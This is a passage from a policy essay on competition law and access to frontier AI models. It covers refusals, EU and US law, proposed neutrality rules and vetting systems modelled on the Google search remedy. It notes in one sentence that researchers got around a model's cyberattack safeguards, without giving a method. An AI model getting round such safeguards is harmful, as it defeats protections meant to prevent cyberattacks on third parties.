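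Another test is whether a narrower restriction would have worked. Anthropic could have offered Mythos to any security company that verified its identity, accepted monitoring and scanned only code it had permission to test. The release of Fable 5 with safeguards against cyberattacks shows that a narrower restriction was possible by June, though it may not have been ready in April. Amazon's researchers soon got around the safeguards, which supports Anthropic's original caution.

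By June, Anthropic had a weaker case for turning away a security company that could meet the same conditions as its existing partners. It might still have lacked the staff to check every applicant, but then it should have told applicants how long they would wait. The Guidelines warn that if a dominant firm ignores a request to connect to its product, this can be evidence that the refusal was unjustified.

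The developer must also treat similar customers alike. The court in *AstraZeneca* noted that the company had behaved differently in different countries, which made its justification less believable. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after cutting off Windsurf, though both competed with Claude Code. The obvious difference between the two was OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, a commercial concern.

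Mythos is harder to judge because Anthropic has not published how it compared individual applicants. Anthropic's security requirements for applicants are a sensible precaution against theft or misuse. Its other criterion, how much damage an attack on the applicant's software could do, measures the benefit of admitting a company. That can justify serving a large company before a small one while places are scarce, but it is not evidence that the small company is unsafe.

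On this evidence, a safety defence would probably have failed for Windsurf and succeeded for Mythos in April. The Mythos defence would have weakened with each month that Anthropic excluded qualified security companies.

### When the law restricts access

The EU AI Act gives developers a stronger basis for caution than Hilti had. It presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act therefore requires developers to make part of the judgement about danger that *Hilti* left to public authorities.

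In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. The code lists limiting API access to vetted users as a possible safeguard, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. A developer could cite it as the kind of soft law that the Guidelines accept as a source of public-interest aims. The Act's security duty would also complicate any order to hand over weights, because the court would need to ensure that the recipient protected them at least as well.

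But neither the AI Act nor the code specifies which customers a developer must accept. In *Deutsche Telekom* (2010), the Court of Justice held that a regulator's approval of a company's charges did not excuse a margin squeeze, because the company could still change its prices. The European Commission also notes that conduct can comply with another law and still break Article 102. A developer could therefore use the AI Act to justify requiring a security check, but not to justify refusing to let a competitor take the check.

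An export-control order is a much stronger justification, because the developer has no choice. After the US order of 12 June 2026, Anthropic would have broken American law by giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The position is less settled before a European authority, because the order comes from a foreign government. The EU forbids its companies to comply with certain American sanctions, but that ban covers only listed laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran. The Guidelines accept that a public ban on selling dangerous substances to certain customers can justify a refusal, and an authority would probably treat the export order the same way.

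The excuse would cover only the models and customers that the order affected, and only while the order was in force. Anthropic could not have used the excuse to withhold its older models.

A government request, such as the one that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, offers less protection than an order. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape liability for fixing prices just because officials knew of the scheme and tacitly approved it. That case involved competitors acting together, so it does not settle whether a single firm is liable for following a request. The request would be good evidence that OpenAI's concern was genuine, but if OpenAI itself chose the partners, it would still have to justify excluding a competitor that could pass the same checks.

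## What would a workable access rule look like?

A lawsuit can settle whether a developer should have supplied a particular customer, but only after the refusal. Lawmakers could instead set the terms of access in advance, and the table compares several ways to do so. Ramzanali and Rajan drafted the neutrality statute. Gaston Besanson and Marcelo Celani propose Neutral Inference in an essay titled *The Inference Bottleneck*, which is also the title of Besanson's formal model. The last row describes a US court's 2025 order against Google, the main precedent for sharing with competitors that have passed a check.

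| Option | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case litigation | One dominant developer | An unlawful refusal | Courts and, in the EU, competition authorities | The developer can try to justify refusing |
| Neutrality statute | Every company that offers a general-purpose model | Offering the model | Left open; perhaps the FTC or FCC | Exceptions for hostile states, listed entities and misuse |
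| Neutral Inference | Developers that control a bottleneck and compete with their customers | Evidence of dependence, a lasting lead and expansion into applications | Auditors, under an authority not yet named | Allows different treatment for objective risks |
| Digital Markets Act | Designated gatekeepers | Size and user numbers in listed services | European Commission | Allows necessary security measures |
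| Public-utility regulation | Licensed suppliers | A law declaring the service a utility | A utility commission | Conditions in the licence |
| Separating models from applications | Developers that sell both | A statute or court order | A regulator or court | No specific rule |
| Publicly owned model | The state | A decision to fund one | The public owner | The owner decides what to release |
| Sharing with vetted competitors, as in *United States v. Google* | One company that broke the law | A court's finding of liability | The court, the plaintiffs and a technical committee | Security standards, audits and a national-security check |

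### A statute instead of lawsuits

Ramzanali and Rajan think lawsuits would be slow and costly, and would become "whack-a-mole" because each order covers only one developer. The Google case supports their point about speed. The government sued in October 2020 and won its final judgment in December 2025, and the appeal is still going on.

They consider three options and prefer an act of Congress. Their draft adapts a section of the Communications Act of 1934 that forbids telephone companies to discriminate unreasonably. AI companies could instead promise to be neutral, but they have little reason to do so without pressure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also write a rule, but companies would certainly challenge it in court.

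Under the draft's general rule, a provider may not discriminate unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, usage limits, reliability or access to new versions. The provider may still charge more for faster service. Because the rule covers new versions, it could stop a developer from reserving each new model for its own coding assistant for a few months. It would not cover a model that the developer uses only for its own research, since no customer gets that model.

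The draft also bans five specific practices. A provider may not:

- bundle a model with a product that customers don't need in order to use it;
- favour its own applications, or companies it has ties with, when computing power is short;
- charge customers for switching models or for using several at once;
- use an application firm's confidential business information to compete with it;
- make access conditional on any of these practices.

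Providers would also have to publish their prices, their reasons for denying service and their policies on service quality. A published service-quality policy would have been useful to Windsurf, which had no such rule to cite when Anthropic decided who would get scarce capacity.

The draft has no size threshold, so a start-up selling access to a small model would have the same duties as Google. Ramzanali and Rajan chose a rule for the whole industry over the approach of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2022 bill that would have required the FTC or the Department of Justice to designate each platform first. Their choice avoids the arguments about market share that make an essential-facility claim hard to win, but it also burdens companies without market power. A revenue threshold would exempt small companies without bringing back the need to prove dominance.

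### Measuring discrimination

Neutral Inference would bind far fewer companies. It applies only if many applications depend on a developer's model and would be costly to switch to another, the model has kept a lead over close substitutes, and the developer has expanded into applications that compete with its customers. Besanson and Celani do not require proof that the model is indispensable. But a sustained lead would still be hard to show in late 2026, because the best model changes every few months and the essay does not specify how long a lead must last.

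A developer that met all three conditions would have to give outside firms service as good as its own applications get, unless differences in cost or risk justified worse service. It would also have to offer similar customers non-discriminatory terms and provide a fast way to settle disputes.

The third duty concerns AI agents that choose other software to complete a task. An agent asked to check code for flaws might always pick its developer's own scanner. The developer would have to record which tools were eligible, which one the agent chose, and whether a business relationship influenced the choice.

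The most useful part of the proposal is its test for poor service. An auditor would send repeated requests and compare the results for customers in the same region, on the same service tier and under the same load. A gap of more than about 15% over seven days would require an explanation. For example, when 95% of Claude Code's requests finish within 4 seconds, the auditor would investigate if the equivalent time for a competitor stayed above 4.6 seconds.

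Some of that gap could have an innocent explanation, since a developer's own application may run closer to its servers. The auditor would need to know how the developer set up its system. Ramzanali and Rajan's statute bans slower service for competitors but provides no way to detect it, so the two proposals would work better together.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers only services on a fixed list, such as search engines, app stores and operating systems. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Gatekeepers then have six months to comply, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

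The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, published on 28 April 2026, concluded that the Digital Markets Act did not need amending. Many respondents to the Commission's consultation had wanted the law to cover AI and cloud computing more fully. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* confirms that generative AI will not be added to the law's list of core platform services for now. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the seven gatekeepers at the time of the review.

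The DMA can cover Gemini when Google builds it into Android or its search engine. But the International Center for Law & Economics points out that the law doesn't cover a standalone developer, however important it becomes, unless its product fits an existing category. A coding firm that buys access to Claude therefore gets no help from the DMA.

The Commission may still designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category already on the list. The category could cover ChatGPT as a product that connects people to other services. It would fit the API poorly, because a coding firm uses the model as an input and does not try to reach ChatGPT's users.

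Under the DMA, the Commission has so far mostly treated AI companies as firms that need access. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must let other AI services work with Android and how it must share search data. The Commission was also investigating whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft, which supply model developers, as gatekeepers for cloud computing.

The European Commission argues in the review that relying on individual competition cases instead of the DMA would have cost more and taken much longer. The Commission is assessing a law it enforces, and its WhatsApp order shows that competition enforcement can sometimes be quick. But that order is temporary and covers one company, whereas the DMA's duties apply to every gatekeeper without a new finding of abuse.

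### Utilities, separation and public models

Some proposals would change the industry more deeply. In 2025, Matt Huber and Holly Buck, whom Ramzanali and Rajan cite, suggested that governments could treat large AI systems as utilities and require reasonable rates and access. A utility commission normally approves prices that cover a company's costs plus a permitted return on its investment. The company often gets protection from competitors in exchange for serving everyone.

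That bargain makes sense for a water network, but it would be a bad one for AI while three developers are still overtaking each other and cutting prices. It could also lead developers to build too many data centres, because, as Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962, a company whose permitted profit depends on its capital has a reason to buy too much of it. Utility regulation would be easier to defend if only one frontier developer remained. A commission could then write security conditions into that developer's licence.

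Separating models from applications would remove a developer's main reason for mistreating application firms. Anthropic would have to sell Claude Code, for example, or run it as a separate company. Congress imposed a similar rule on railways in 1906. It barred them from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because railways that owned coal mines could deny transport to competing mines. Three years later the Supreme Court let railways carry coal from companies whose shares they owned, which created a large loophole. An AI rule would therefore need to cover investments such as OpenAI's stake in Harvey.

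The line between models and applications would also be hard to draw. A chatbot is both, and developers improve their models by watching how people use their coding tools. Separation would not have preserved Windsurf's access to Claude, because Anthropic mainly wanted to keep Claude away from OpenAI. A model developer with no applications could have refused access for the same reason.

A publicly owned model would give firms another supplier without forcing private developers to do anything. Switzerland made a start in September 2025, when two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters, and published the weights and details of the training data. Apertus was well behind the frontier, so it is useful to a firm that translates documents but not to one that needs the best coding model. A government that built a frontier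 model would have to decide whether publishing the weights was safe.

### Google's "qualified competitors"

Vetted access lies between selling a product to everyone and reserving it for a few partners. Anyone can apply, but only applicants who pass a check are given access. The most detailed attempt to run such a system for competitors comes from the Google search case.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Because the data-sharing order is a remedy for those contracts, the plaintiffs did not have to prove that Google's data was an essential facility. The case is therefore a precedent for how to run forced access, but it does not establish when a court should order it.

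*Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) requires Google to share information from its web index and data on how people use its search engine, both at marginal cost. Google must also supply competitors with search results and text advertisements under five-year licences. AI companies can apply if their products answer questions on a wide range of topics. The order to share user data excludes trade secrets, including trained language models, so nobody can use it to demand Gemini's weights.

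To become a "qualified competitor", an applicant must:

- meet data-security standards and agree to regular security and privacy audits;
- show that it has a plan to invest and compete in the search or search-advertising market, or with the companies in it;
- pose no risk to US national security;
- apply for recertification every year.

A five-member technical committee advises on these decisions. The federal government, a group of states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. Google pays for the committee, but its members may not normally have worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months. The plaintiffs (the Department of Justice and the states) make the final decision on certification, although Google can object in court.

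Several of the safeguards in the Google ruling would suit AI models. A competitor may use the shared data only to serve its own users and may not resell it. Before Google shares data about users, it must apply privacy techniques such as adding random noise and grouping people so that no individual stands out (National Taxpayers Union's *Google Antitrust Ruling*). Google must answer search queries from people but not computer-generated ones. A similar limit on an AI model would make distillation harder, though it would also block many legitimate agents.

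The judgment also limits how much competitors can depend on Google. In the first year, a competitor can get Google's results for at most 40% of its US queries, and that limit falls over five years as the competitor builds its own search engine. A similar condition would make sense for an AI company that was training its own frontier model, but little sense for a coding firm that never meant to train one.

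The parties disagreed about who should control the vetting. Google (2025) objected to giving the plaintiffs sole control over privacy and security safeguards, but the judge let the plaintiffs decide after consulting the committee. Courthouse News reported that a Department of Justice lawyer urged him not to put too many limits on who could qualify.

Another dispute was over Google's access to applicants' business plans, which would reveal how they meant to compete with it. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May lets Google see the information behind a certification only if Google believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object. The judge feared that wider access would discourage companies from talking openly to the committee. AI start-ups applying to a developer's own programme have no such protection and may have to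 describe their products to a company that could copy them.

### The appeal

Most of the judgment took effect on 3 February 2026. Google had already asked the judge to pause data sharing while it appealed, because it could not recover its trade secrets if it won the appeal (The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026)). The judge refused on 7 May because sharing was still months away. According to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), the Department of Justice must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a pause.

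In its appeal, Google argues that the judge never measured how much of its success came from the illegal contracts. It also sees no legal basis for helping generative AI companies, whose products did not exist when it signed the contracts (PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026)). The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) supports Google and opposes court-created duties to deal.

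The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, defends the sharing and the inclusion of AI products. The government is also appealing against the judge's refusal to ban Google's payments for default placement. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has complained to the trial court that the enforcers want measures beyond the court's order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

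If the appeals court removes AI companies from the remedy, it will be harder to use a search case to help firms in a neighbouring market, but Congress could still create a similar system by statute. The delay in sharing data is a more serious warning for AI. Eight months after the judge chose the remedy, no competitor had received any data. Frontier developers can replace their best models more than once in that time, so a vetting body for AI would have to be set up before anyone needed it.

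### Who should check the applicants?

AI developers already run their own vetting programmes, including Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's for security work. In 2025 OpenAI announced a less restricted version of GPT-5 for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. These programmes widen access without a court order, and each developer can change its conditions quickly when it discovers a new danger.

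The problem is that a developer may be judging its own competitors. For dangerous pathogens, the United States government vets who gets access rather than leaving the decision entirely to the laboratory that supplies the sample. A laboratory that wants to work with anthrax or Ebola must register with a federal health or agriculture agency, and the FBI screens the people who will handle the pathogen.

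An access rule for AI models could divide the work in a similar way. The developer, which knows the model best, would describe the danger and propose security conditions. An independent body would set the final conditions and test applicants against them. The government would check applicants for sanctions and links to hostile states, and a court could review a refusal. This would make it harder for a developer to exclude a competitor and for an official to reward a political ally.

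The developer should still be able to suspend a customer at once if it sees an attack. The Google judgment contains two possible procedures for this. If Google believes in good faith that a competitor has broken its licence for search results, Google can exercise its contractual rights immediately, but must tell the committee at the same time. For advertisements, Google must give notice first, and an objection from the plaintiffs can delay action by two weeks or more. The first procedure is much better suited to a model that can write working cyberattacks.

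### Two requests under the neutrality statute

The neutrality statute is the most fully drafted rule for AI models. Suppose an American coding firm asks for access to Claude Opus 5.5 through the public API, and Anthropic refuses because its terms forbid customers from building competing products.

The draft covers Anthropic because it offers a general-purpose model. The firm would compare how Anthropic treats it with how Anthropic treats other business customers and Claude Code. But the draft forbids discrimination between "customers", including those the provider owns, and Anthropic could use this wording as a loophole by arguing that Claude Code is a product, not a customer. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly mean to cover a provider's own uses, so Congress would need to tighten the wording.

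If Anthropic sells the same model to similar businesses, the firm should win even without a comparison to Claude Code. A ban that shuts out coding assistants looks like unreasonable discrimination. A ban on distillation would be more likely to be upheld, because a firm that copies a model is not in the same position as one that builds on it. The draft does not mention either kind of ban.

None of the exceptions would apply. The firm would get the published price, the same model versions as similar customers and a fair share of any scarce capacity. It might still argue with Anthropic over the price of Claude Code subscriptions, but it would not have to prove that Anthropic was dominant or that Claude was indispensable.

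The customer's ownership could change the result. The draft lets a provider refuse companies controlled by a foreign adversary, and the law it takes that definition from counts a 20% stake held by owners based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as control. Ramzanali and Rajan would still expect Anthropic to supply the coding firm if OpenAI bought it, since they think their rule would have protected Windsurf. Anthropic could reply that a customer owned by a rival developer is not similarly situated.

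Suppose a German security company asks Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which it wants to use to look for flaws in banks' software. Germany is not a foreign adversary, and the company is not on any sanctions list. During an export ban like the one in June 2026, Anthropic would have to refuse, and the statute would allow this. Once the ban ended, the company could demand the same treatment as an American competitor that already had the model.

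Anthropic would answer that its existing customers had passed a security check. Ramzanali and Rajan evidently want to let it refuse dangerous customers, but their draft is badly worded on this point. It states that nothing requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", which literally excuses Anthropic from guarding against misuse.

Even with better wording, the exception would lack a standard of proof, a deadline for decisions and an independent check on whether the safety reason is genuine. Anthropic would have to publish its criteria, but it would also be the one applying them. The German company might win a right to equal treatment and then wait months for Anthropic to decide whether it qualified.

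Adding a vetting system like Google's would help. An outside body could inspect each applicant's security, limit the applicant to scanning code it had permission to test, and renew approval each year. Applicants that passed would get Mythos at the price other customers paid. The rule should drop the requirement that applicants plan to compete, because a hospital or the EU's cybersecurity agency could have a good reason to use the model without competing with anyone.

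The national-security check would remain a weakness of the rule for foreign applicants, because officials in Washington could block the company even if Germany's cybersecurity authority vouched for it.

### Where power and safety pull apart

In the coding firm's case, limiting a developer's power barely reduces safety, because Claude Opus 5.5 is already on general sale. Published refusal policies and a ban on using customers' confidential information also reduce the developer's power without making attacks easier.

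In the German company's case, competition and safety conflict less than they seem to. Giving the company access would weaken the advantage of the firms Anthropic chose first, and audits and monitoring can reduce the added risk of theft or misuse. A secret list of favoured customers would be worse for competition than a public system with the same checks, and probably no safer.

A developer needs to be able to switch a model off within minutes if a customer starts attacking hospitals, but it could use the same power against a newspaper or an opposition party. Independent review of each shutoff within a few days would be a reasonable compromise in ordinary times, but it would come too late during an attempted coup. Only separate copies of the weights would help then, and even a holder that had passed every check could have its copy stolen.
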